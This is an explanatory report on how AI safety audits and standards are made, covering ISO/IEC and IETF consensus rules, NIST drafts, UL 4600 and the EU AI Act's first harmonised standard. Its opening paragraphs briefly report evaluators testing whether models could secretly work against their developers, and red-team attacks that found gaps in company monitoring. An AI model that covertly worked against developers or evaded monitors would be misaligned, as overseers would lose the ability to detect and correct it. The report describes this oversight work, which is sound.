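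ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, but mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than auditing.

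### Can audits begin before the criteria exist?

Manheim and colleagues fear that audits without good standards will become "safety washing", in which a company uses a shallow check to look responsible. Readers may also overestimate what an auditor has done. A financial auditor promises only reasonable assurance, but many people believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud. AI evaluators can promise even less. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

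However, auditors can find failures without a complete set of criteria. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI over three weeks, with similar results. People can agree that such vulnerabilities need fixing without agreeing on what "safe" means. A test that found no vulnerabilities would prove much less, because the attackers may just have been weak.

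Audits can also help people write the missing criteria. If several auditors find that companies test one model and release another, a committee has a good reason to require proof that the two match. If reviewers keep asking for the same missing evidence, the committee can use their requests as a draft list of what every developer should supply. This argument supports starting with narrow audits that state their limits and expire when the system changes, but not issuing a certificate that declares a whole company safe.

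Developers are already trying to shape those criteria. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside tests, and the company hopes these recommendations will inform emerging standards. OpenAI has practical experience that a committee would need, but it has a reason to prefer tests that its models can pass.

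## How do standards bodies deal with disagreement?

OpenAI can publish its recommendations for outside tests at any time, but before they could become an international standard, countries' standards bodies would have to accept the project, debate the text and approve it in a vote. Internet engineers and US government agencies handle objections differently. With any of these methods, drafters often reach agreement by leaving part of the dispute for someone else to settle.

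### A draft's route through ISO and IEC

At ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts after hearing from companies, researchers and others at home. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, writes the AI standards. When Roberts and Ziosi studied it, SC 42 had 45 countries as full members and 25 as observers.

ISO and IEC used to have partly separate procedures. ISO (2026) announced a single rulebook, which took effect on 5 October. Under these Directives, published by ISO/IEC (2026), a draft international standard goes through five stages before publication:

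| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Full members vote on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and at least five countries in favour that will supply experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, often on several drafts in turn | Consensus among full members, as judged by the chair |
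| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of full members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same as at enquiry |

(Committees with 16 or fewer full members need experts from only four countries. A committee can skip the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.)

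Suppose a working group writes that developers shall test chatbots "appropriately". One country comments that this is too vague and proposes testing by an outside laboratory. Another replies that such laboratories could leak its companies' secrets. The committee must respond to both comments but does not have to accept either. It can keep revising and recirculating the draft until the chair decides there is a consensus or the members abandon the draft.

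The Directives repeat the Guide 2 definition of consensus, which is general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major group with a stake in the standard. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if it appears in the minutes, conflicts with what the rest of the committee has agreed, and continues to be supported by an important part of those concerned.

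The committee's leaders decide which interests are important and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition from one of them. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can go ahead if they fail. When the chair doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

At the enquiry stage, a vote replaces the chair's judgement. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If only full members vote, the limit on negative votes is the stricter rule, so the draft needs 75% in favour. The two-thirds rule matters when other countries vote too. For example, if full members vote 20 to 10 in favour and ten other countries vote yes, the draft just meets both requirements.

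Abstentions do not count, which can give a minority of members a lot of power. If 20 of SC 42's 45 full members abstained and no country outside the full membership voted, a draft could pass by 19 votes to 6 with support from only 42% of full members. It would fail if one of those 19 countries voted no instead.

A country that would approve a text only if the committee changed it must vote no and give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. This rule stops governments from blocking a text without explanation. It is awkward, though, for a country that accepts all the measurements but thinks the remaining risk is too high, because its delegates may have to present that view as a fault in the test method.

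A full member can appeal within eight weeks if it believes the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Appeals can go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the technical management board and finally to the council board. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the approval stage. A company or campaign group that disagrees with a decision has to persuade a national body to appeal.

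Under the new rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. The deadline limits how long two rivals can wait for each other to give in. It also helps members that want no standard at all, because they now know how long they have to hold out.

### Rough consensus among internet engineers

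The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose delays Simcoe measured, has no members, so it has no list of people entitled to vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group has to address every technical objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. The chair can move on once the group has seriously considered a problem and has good reasons to accept it, even if the person who raised it is still unhappy.

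The number of people on each side matters little. Suppose 100 engineers support a new protocol, and a few others warn that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers their objection, there is no consensus. In another of Resnick's examples, a group has already explained why it prefers a proven algorithm to an elegant new one, and the new algorithm's advocate recruits 100 colleagues to write in support of it. If the chair asks each of them for more information and none replies, the chair can still declare rough consensus for the proven algorithm.

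At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they prefer. The hum shows where to start the discussion, and because nobody can count hums precisely, it is less likely than a show of hands to look like a vote. Resnick also advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with an option, because asking whether everyone likes it invites complaints about taste.

Resnick rejects deals in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because the final text then contains two unsolved problems. Urpelainen's case for trading across issues assumes that each side gives up something it would merely like to have, such as its own format for incident reports. Resnick's objection is stronger if one side gives up a warning that a safeguard doesn't work.

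Rough consensus would suit some disputes about AI controls. If an engineer objects that a filter misses requests written in cipher, the group can test the filter and fix it, or explain why another safeguard makes the gap harmless. But if someone objects that one failure in 10,000 is too many, the chair has no technical grounds for calling the objection answered. The method also depends on people showing up to make a technical case, which the public rarely does. Resnick wrote about it partly because the engineers were slipping back into something close to majority voting.

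Similarly, ISO and IEC committees must address sustained opposition but can overrule it. But at ISO and IEC, countries then vote, so a committee chair who dismisses a serious objection can still lose the ballot.

### NIST's public drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not need consensus for its own guidance. It publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and then decides on the text. In March 2025 it began using the same method to write "zero drafts", proposed standards that are as complete as it can make them, which it submits to standards bodies as the basis for new projects. NIST aims to speed up AI standards and hear from people who do not sit on committees.

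Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* shows that NIST's pilot covers two of the four topics the agency first proposed: public documentation of datasets and models, and ways to test AI systems. NIST left out technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks, and a common map of AI concepts and system designs. It chose the topics based on public comments and tried to avoid overlap with existing projects.

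NIST published its draft on documentation in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September. Once the draft is final, NIST will send it to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, where other countries can rewrite or reject it. According to *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), NIST will then be just one of many participants.

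Sixteen months passed between the launch of the pilot and this first full draft, so the pilot will save time only if the early work shortens the formal process by more than sixteen months. The pilot has widened participation, since anyone can send an email, but some campaigners told Roberts and Ziosi that they would not have meaningful influence unless they could participate fully in the committees.

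### How drafters turn a dispute into text

When members cannot agree on a requirement, drafters can often find wording that everyone will accept, most easily by narrowing the scope. Many people asked NIST to cover the documentation of entire AI systems, including the software around a model. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) left systems out because researchers and companies had less experience documenting them. The 2026 draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters that check a chatbot's answers.

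A company could therefore follow the standard without describing the safeguard its customers rely on most. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American digital rights group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. Amironesei and Dunietz reply that they have found no principled way to include some components without covering the whole system. A narrow standard can still be useful, but it doesn't settle how to document the product people use.

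Standards bodies can also require a process instead of a result. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also check its own performance and correct its failures. Members who disagree about how often a model may give dangerous advice can all accept a duty to investigate the problem.

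Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that a regulator can tell companies which technology to use if the companies are much alike, or set a target if it can measure the result. When companies differ a lot and results are hard to measure, it can require each company to make its own plan for reducing the risk. Food producers, for example, have to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each one, monitor them and keep records.

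Having companies write their own plans makes use of what they know about their operations, which they usually understand better than outsiders do. This seems to fit AI, where one company may train a model and another may use it to screen job applicants. But a company's idea of a good plan may differ from the public's, and a company may write a plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer therefore stress that a regulator still has to check what companies do.

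Planning duties can produce real improvements. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) found that American factories in states with mandatory pollution-prevention planning reduced their toxic releases by more than factories in other states. But researchers could measure those releases because factories already had to report them. Nobody has an equivalent count of the harm that AI systems cause, so it would be harder to tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 is working.

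In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out another limit by comparing AI with information security, where ISO 27001 covers how a company manages risk. An AI standard must also deal with how a model behaves after release, which can change when the model gets a request nobody anticipated. ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish whether a well-managed company's model is safe.

Drafters can also weaken a requirement by changing its verb. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement that a user must meet to claim conformity, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" gives permission. NIST asked reviewers of its outline which parts of its templates to make required, recommended or suggested. Of the eight main fields in the resulting template for models, only the one that identifies the model is required. A field on how the organisation governs its work is recommended, and the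 other six, including training and evaluation, are optional.

The draft's wording leaves each developer to decide how much to disclose, so a developer could publish a conforming document with no test results. A developer that does include test results has to put them in the right field, which would at least make documents easier to compare. A default profile attached to the draft has more detailed requirements, but an organisation can use a different profile.

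Standards bodies can also put contested material in an annex. A normative annex is part of what users must follow, while an informative one only gives background. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, which is informative, lists objectives that an organisation might have for its AI systems, including fairness, safety and limiting environmental damage. Supporters of each objective can point to its inclusion. But a company can get a certificate without adopting every objective, and the annex does not rank them, so each company decides what to do when, for example, safety and privacy conflict.

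When a committee cannot agree on one level of strictness, it can include several in the standard. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level allows between one in a million and one in 100,000 dangerous failures per hour. The highest requires a rate a thousand times lower. This lets one standard cover both minor hazards and potential disasters, but people can still disagree about which level a particular machine needs, because that depends on how much risk they will tolerate.

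Drafters can even let each organisation that uses a standard set its own threshold. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to establish criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. If one company accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of serious harm and another accepts only 1 in a million, both can conform, provided each applies its own criteria properly. NIST's planned draft on testing also builds on requirements that each organisation defines for itself. This is sensible when the risk falls mainly on the organisation, but when it falls on strangers, they have no say in the threshold.

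If all of this fails, a committee can issue a report instead of a standard. An ISO or IEC technical report contains no requirements, recommendations or permissions, and it needs only a simple majority for approval. SC 42 published one on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, in 2021. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the report treats bias as a special kind of accuracy problem and does not directly address fairness. It gave engineers a common way to discuss measurement but left to others the moral question of who deserves what treatment.

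A technical specification can contain requirements but needs only a two-thirds majority, so it suits subjects that are still developing or drafts that could not win approval as full standards. Unlike full international standards, technical specifications can offer competing solutions to the same problem. In 2024 ISO and IEC published one on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791. It does not focus on language models, so its methods may not transfer well to them. The two documents show that a report can be a step toward a firmer document, at least on the technical part of a dispute.

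### UL 4600 and the duty to make an argument

Makers of self-driving cars disagree about sensors, software and how many test miles are enough. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, leaves those choices to each developer but requires the developer to write a safety case for the vehicle and have an independent assessor examine it.

The standard is much more specific than a general instruction to assess risks. It lists many matters that the safety case has to address, such as unusual road users, sensor failures, maintenance and misuse of the vehicle. It also gives examples of good practice and warns of common mistakes in reasoning. Some items are mandatory, some are required unless they cannot apply to the vehicle, and the rest are recommendations of varying strength. The assessor has the same lists, so a developer can't pass simply by overlooking a listed hazard.

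The developer must also keep checking the argument after the vehicle is on the road. If a safety case assumes that the car fails to detect a pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, the developer has to track measures that would reveal whether that assumption is wrong, and revise the safety case if it is. A similar rule for AI models could require developers to monitor how often new jailbreaks appear and reopen the safety case if they appear more often than predicted.

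UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, sets no pass mark for driving performance and no general limit on acceptable risk. The developer proposes the criteria, and the assessor checks whether the evidence shows that the vehicle meets them. People who disagreed about technology could therefore support the same standard, but a government still has to decide whether a self-driving car must be as safe as an average driver or much safer. The standard's lists of what developers should consider would also be harder to write for a general-purpose AI model, which has many more uses than a car.

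### How evidence reversed a password rule

In the early 2000s Bill Burr, then a manager at NIST, wrote advice that led many organisations to demand complicated passwords and make people change them about every 90 days. Burr had little data on the passwords people chose and relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s, but regular changes seemed sensible because a stolen password would soon stop working.

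People who had to change a password often altered it only slightly, for example from "Summer1" to "Summer2". Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, used old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts to test how easily an attacker could exploit this. An attacker who knew a user's previous password could guess the new one within about five attempts for 17% of accounts. With a copy of the encrypted passwords and a few seconds of computing time for each, the attacker could work out 41% of the new ones.

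In 2017 NIST reversed its advice and said that organisations should not force regular password changes unless there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. Burr, who wrote the earlier advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of what he had done. In 2025 NIST strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

This dispute was easier to settle than many arguments about AI controls, because both sides wanted the same thing and researchers could check whether the rule achieved it. Even so, NIST took seven years after the study to issue new advice, and the old rule had spread well beyond NIST. In 2022 the payment card industry's security standard still listed changing passwords every 90 days as one way to comply when a password was the only protection. Similar studies could show that a required AI filter does not work, but they could not settle how many harmless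 requests it should be allowed to block.

### What the people who write standards think

Journalists cannot attend ISO and IEC meetings, and participants are not allowed to publicly discuss what others said there. Roberts and Ziosi therefore interviewed 50 experts who write AI standards, use them or work for rival bodies. They chose these experts for their range of views, so the results show which problems exist but not how common each opinion is.

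Most interviewees thought international standards could help make language models fairer, but many doubted that technical committees could handle questions about values. One said that standards grew out of measuring devices, whereas fairness depends on the circumstances. Another thought it would be illegal to deploy a system in Britain under a standard based on the American "four-fifths rule". The rule treats a hiring process as potentially discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. More optimistic interviewees thought committees could give technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

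Participation is also uneven. SC 42 has members from all over the world, but countries in the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain. Small companies and civil society groups struggle to find the time, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Another contrasted people whom big technology companies pay to work on standards 80 hours a week with campaigners who can barely manage five.

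The rule of one country, one vote limits large companies' influence less than it seems to. Some interviewees said that large companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. But OpenAI and some other leading AI companies were said to be largely absent and to prefer faster bodies. A standard may therefore reflect the views of established technology firms without having the support of the companies that build the most advanced models.

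Wider participation also has drawbacks. Some newcomers can't attend regularly, and others join late and reopen points that the committee had nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi found that ISO standards took 18, 24 or 36 months, depending on the track. ISO has since replaced those tracks with the single 36-month limit. It has also introduced a new adoption process to replace the procedures by which SC 42 could take over another organisation's finished document, but it is too early to know whether the new process is quicker.

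Roberts and Ziosi argued that newer bodies should not replace ISO and IEC for AI safety standards, even though internet engineers largely replaced them for internet standards. Their reason was that safety standards need more outside pressure than compatibility standards, and ISO and IEC can supply some of it through their links to governments and certification schemes. Asking the two bodies to work much faster, however, could weaken the consensus procedures that give their standards authority.

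That is why they would leave the details that change quickly to AI safety institutes and industry groups. For example, an international standard could require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and refer to tests that a safety institute keeps up to date.

This would keep outdated tests out of standards that are slow to revise. But whoever controls the tests would control much of what the standard means in practice, and the faster bodies often work closely with the developers. ISO and IEC have formal links with two such organisations, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. Roberts and Ziosi found that ISO and IEC's links with the government safety institutes, which have less commercial interest in easy tests, appeared weak. Roberts and Ziosi also based their advice on a study of fairness in language models, but a committee dealing with the theft of model weights might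 have fewer conflicts over values.

### Is it too early for AI standards?

While standards bodies wait for agreement, companies and governments write their own rules. NIST has heard repeatedly that AI standards are needed soon to prevent fragmentation. Wasi and colleagues argue that incompatible national rules hurt small companies most, since each new market requires another set of assessments. Urpelainen's study of chemical testing suggests that agreement becomes harder once countries have built institutions around different rules.

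The main argument for waiting is that drafters may choose the wrong rule and be unable to get rid of it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive.

The ISO and IEC timetable makes the problem worse for AI. A project can take three years to reach approval, and the first edition of a standard can then stand for five years before the committee has to review it. A test the drafters wrote at the start could be eight years old by then. The committee can revise the standard earlier, but only if its members agree to start another project.

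Critics also fear that established companies will capture standards. Wasi and colleagues warn that these companies can shut out competitors by shaping standards around their own tools or making compliance too expensive. They propose open, machine-readable labels that state a model's measured bias, energy use and data sources, in a format that drafters can update piece by piece. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a common requirement after a US executive order made it a condition of selling to the government. A common label could lower costs for small firms, but someone must still choose the measures, and an established company may prefer the ones on which it does well.

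Early standards can also give false assurance. A hospital that sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may think an independent body has found a chatbot safe, when the auditor has only examined how the company manages its AI. This could be worse than having no certificate if the hospital would otherwise have tested the chatbot itself. But a clear statement of what the certificate covers would prevent some of the confusion, and even a weak standard can expose companies that do nothing.

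These risks are much smaller for some subjects than for others. If a committee chooses a poor format for incident reports, companies can convert their records later. Common definitions are also fairly easy to correct, and they simplify later debates. Requiring a fixed refusal rate or banning a particular training method could do more damage, because developers would design their products around the rule and some would then have a reason to defend it.

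ISO and IEC already have a provisional type of document for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification. It can pass by a simple majority, and it expires within six years unless the committee turns it into another type of document. Several can exist on the same subject, so companies could try rival methods before a committee chooses one. Companies could also pick the most lenient specification until someone with authority decides which one applies.

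## What happened when Europe wrote standards for its AI Act?

The European Commission decides which AI standards count in law in the European Union. It requests a standard, private organisations write it, and the Commission accepts or rejects the result. In October 2026 it accepted the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, more than three years after its first request.

### How the Act leaves the details to a committee

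Apart from a few bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, helps the police or controls critical infrastructure. Articles 9 to 15 cover subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, mostly in broad terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Article 17 requires the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market, to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

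Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For AI these are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain and Türkiye. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025.

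A standard gains legal force when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers, according to the Commission's 2025 request. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so a company that follows the quality management standard gets no presumption that its system is accurate or secure. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has pointed out that following a harmonised standard can be the only practical way.

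The Commission assesses a standard against a checklist before publishing a reference to it. The requirements should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and other people should be able to repeat the tests. This makes it harder for JTC 21 to settle a dispute by using vague wording or leaving the threshold to each company. The requirements should also concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, which is an awkward fit for Article 17 because that article is about how a company organises its work.

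The Commission also gets involved much earlier. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but don't vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

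### The decision to speed up

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but no standard had reached public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment and national members vote. Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

On 30 September, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work froze new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, reports in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the boards went further at a meeting on 14–16 October. The boards asked the committee to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passed its public enquiry to be published without the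 usual second ballot, the formal vote.

Some JTC 21 experts objected. The committee's chair and the heads of its working groups and projects responded with an implementation plan meant to take their concerns into account.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They argued that the process would remain open because the working groups would still see each draft and make final comments before the enquiry, and the enquiry would not change.

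That answers part of the case against the measures, but a working group that comments on a finished text still has less influence than one that writes it, since members can no longer hold up a clause until the others agree to change it. Dropping the formal vote also removes the national members' chance to check what happened to their comments. Under the new procedure, JTC 21 would publish a successful draft first and deal with comments on it in the next version. But a late standard doesn't help anyone comply, and a small group can make a long technical text consistent far more easily than a large one.

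### How a unanimous draft failed

On 14 October 2025, as the boards' meeting began, a JTC 21 working group agreed unanimously on the text of prEN 18286, a draft European standard on quality management. It was the first of the requested standards to go to public enquiry.

A draft has to pass two tests at this stage. At least 55% of the national members that vote must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the combined population of the voting countries. Abstentions don't count. If 20 of 30 voting countries were in favour, the draft would pass the first test with 67%, but it would fail the second if those 20 countries had only 60% of the population.

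When the enquiry closed in January 2026, the draft had failed both tests. It had also received 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, which is more than 20 per page for a draft of roughly 55 pages.

Every expert present supported the draft, but fewer than 55% of the national bodies that voted did. One likely reason is that different people were deciding. JTC 21 had fewer than 200 eligible participants in 2025, while a national body also hears from companies, regulators and campaigners who have never attended a meeting. Some of these people may have first seen the text during the enquiry.

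The new shortcut may also have led some countries to vote against the draft. If the draft passed, JTC 21 could publish it at once and leave the comments for a later version, but if it failed, the committee would have to revise it first. A country that broadly liked the text but wanted a few changes therefore had a reason to vote no. The voting figures alone can't show how many countries reasoned this way.

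The project's editor then proposed an answer to each of the more than a thousand comments, and experts who disagreed could ask JTC 21 to reconsider. The group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March for those requests, which let it concentrate on the disputes instead of discussing every comment.

Because the enquiry had failed, the revised text went to a formal vote after all, and this time it passed. Published dates for the later steps differ, partly because some are forecasts and partly because approval, publication and legal effect are separate events:

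| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on the draft |
| 22 January 2026 | Closing date of the public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication of EN 18286:2026 |
| 14 October 2026 | The reference appears in the Official Journal |

The June date comes from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard. The entry also gives a forecast publication date of 4 August, but CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the finished standard a few days earlier. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and the Official Journal reference to 14 October. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the Commission published the reference through Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and that it gives a presumption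 of conformity with Article 17.

### What changed in the text

The catalogue entry shows the final scope beside that of the October 2025 draft. The draft was for "organizations that provide AI systems" of any kind. The final version adds that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk systems, the only systems that Article 17 covers. This makes it clearer to other providers, such as a company that makes a spelling checker, that the standard was not written mainly for them.

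The draft also covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, but the final scope leaves out "improvement". International management standards usually expect an organisation to keep improving, whereas Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act. The deletion therefore brings the scope closer to the law, in line with the Commission's demand that harmonised standards follow the legislation. JTC 21 may have had other reasons for removing the word.

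Most of the draft dealt with procedures. A provider would have to identify the rules that apply to it, plan how to comply, manage its data and suppliers, control changes to its systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Procedures for consulting people about their fundamental rights were in an informative annex, so a provider could claim conformity without following them.

The consumer organisation ANEC, which had worked on the standard from the start, welcomed its approval. In CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC argued that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, giving consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. That is a reasonable claim about procedures, but whether a particular hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends mostly on the standards for risk, data and bias,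 which JTC 21 had not finished.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission considered using an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. Using it could have saved time, and a company that sells in many countries would have needed only one management system and one set of audits.

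In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring software wrongly refuses loans to immigrants more often than to other customers. Under ISO's definition, the bank might record a risk to its reputation and weigh it against the money the software saves. Under the Act's definition, the wrongful refusals are the harm, even if they never damage the bank's reputation.

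ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on individuals and society. But the EN 18286 draft gives a company less freedom than ISO/IEC 42001 does to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, because it defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers.

ETUC's December 2025 newsletter raises the more practical objection that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything the Act requires of a quality management system. JTC 21 still put ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate vote for adoption as an ordinary European standard, which would carry no presumption of conformity with the Act. The EN 18286 draft included a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the international standard can reuse some of its work.

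A company can manage its AI well by its own criteria and still break the law. Europe's choice creates some duplication for companies that need both standards.

### What is an acceptable risk to a fundamental right?

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, raises a harder problem because the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance.

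Engineers have long set limits for physical injury, as the aviation and nuclear figures show. Violations of rights are harder to count. A hiring tool might screen 10,000 qualified applicants, 500 of whom have a disability, and wrongly reject 2% of those without a disability and 6% of those with one, or 220 people in all. The developer might then reduce the error rate to 1% for applicants without a disability but leave it at 6% for those with one.

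The total falls to 125, so the new version would be safer under a standard that counted mistakes. But disabled applicants, who were three times as likely as others to be wrongly rejected, are now six times as likely, so it would be worse under a standard that compared groups. A committee has to choose between these measures, or decide how to combine them, before anyone can calculate whether the risk is acceptable.

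EU law limits the choice, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a restriction on a right only if it has a basis in law, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. A company therefore cannot justify unlawful discrimination against a few people by pointing to faster service for thousands. But many cases are less clear. For example, an exam-monitoring system that records students at home intrudes on their privacy, and whether that is proportionate depends on how much cheating it prevents and whether a less intrusive method would work.

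A standard could handle this by setting numerical limits, such as a maximum difference between groups' error rates. An examiner can check these easily, but prEN 18228 is meant for a broad range of products and services, and a figure that suits hiring may be wrong for policing. The standard could instead rule out anything unlawful and rank the remaining risks by severity, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. Or it could require the provider to consult the people affected and explain its decision. That allows for differences between cases but, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets each provider set the threshold.

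The draft that the working group finished in December 2025 leaned towards describing how to judge risk rather than setting a limit on it. According to ETUC, the draft set out ways to determine whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk", and it included the needs of vulnerable people. The group had worked through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the text, a sign of how much the experts disagreed.

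The group had also set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks so it could finish sooner, and it planned to develop the catalogue as a separate project in 2026. The catalogue would make risks harder to overlook, as the lists in UL 4600 do, but people would still have to decide which ones are acceptable.

A method without a limit would have more serious consequences here than in an ordinary voluntary standard. If the Commission accepts it, a provider could choose a lenient criterion, apply it correctly and then be legally presumed to manage risk adequately. An authority could still challenge the provider, but it would have to overcome that presumption. The Commission's rule against arbitrary choices gives it a reason to reject such a text, although the Act leaves the meaning of "acceptable" open.

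### Who makes these choices?

Decisions like these are partly political, so campaigners wanted to know who was making them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public could not find out who employed the experts, who the consultants' clients were, or what the minutes of meetings contained. It wanted rules on balance, transparency and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

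Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights. It also cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

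The Commission accepted that it has to monitor the work and assess the results, but argued that a draft isn't part of EU law until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the court's ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The Commission could not say whom the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or employer.

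The Commission responded to the charge of corporate dominance by saying that writing technical rules takes industry expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. It also cited a spring 2025 survey of JTC 21, in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia.

That survey is weaker evidence than it seems. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 responded, and the committee does not guarantee that they were representative. If 74 of them came from outside industry, they would make up just over half of respondents, but only 38% of eligible participants if the 49 who did not respond all worked for companies. "Independent" experts could also include consultants with corporate clients, one of the complainant's concerns.

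Groups outside big business have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since the group began. The EU pays both organizations, along with ANEC and an environmental coalition, a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all kinds of standards.

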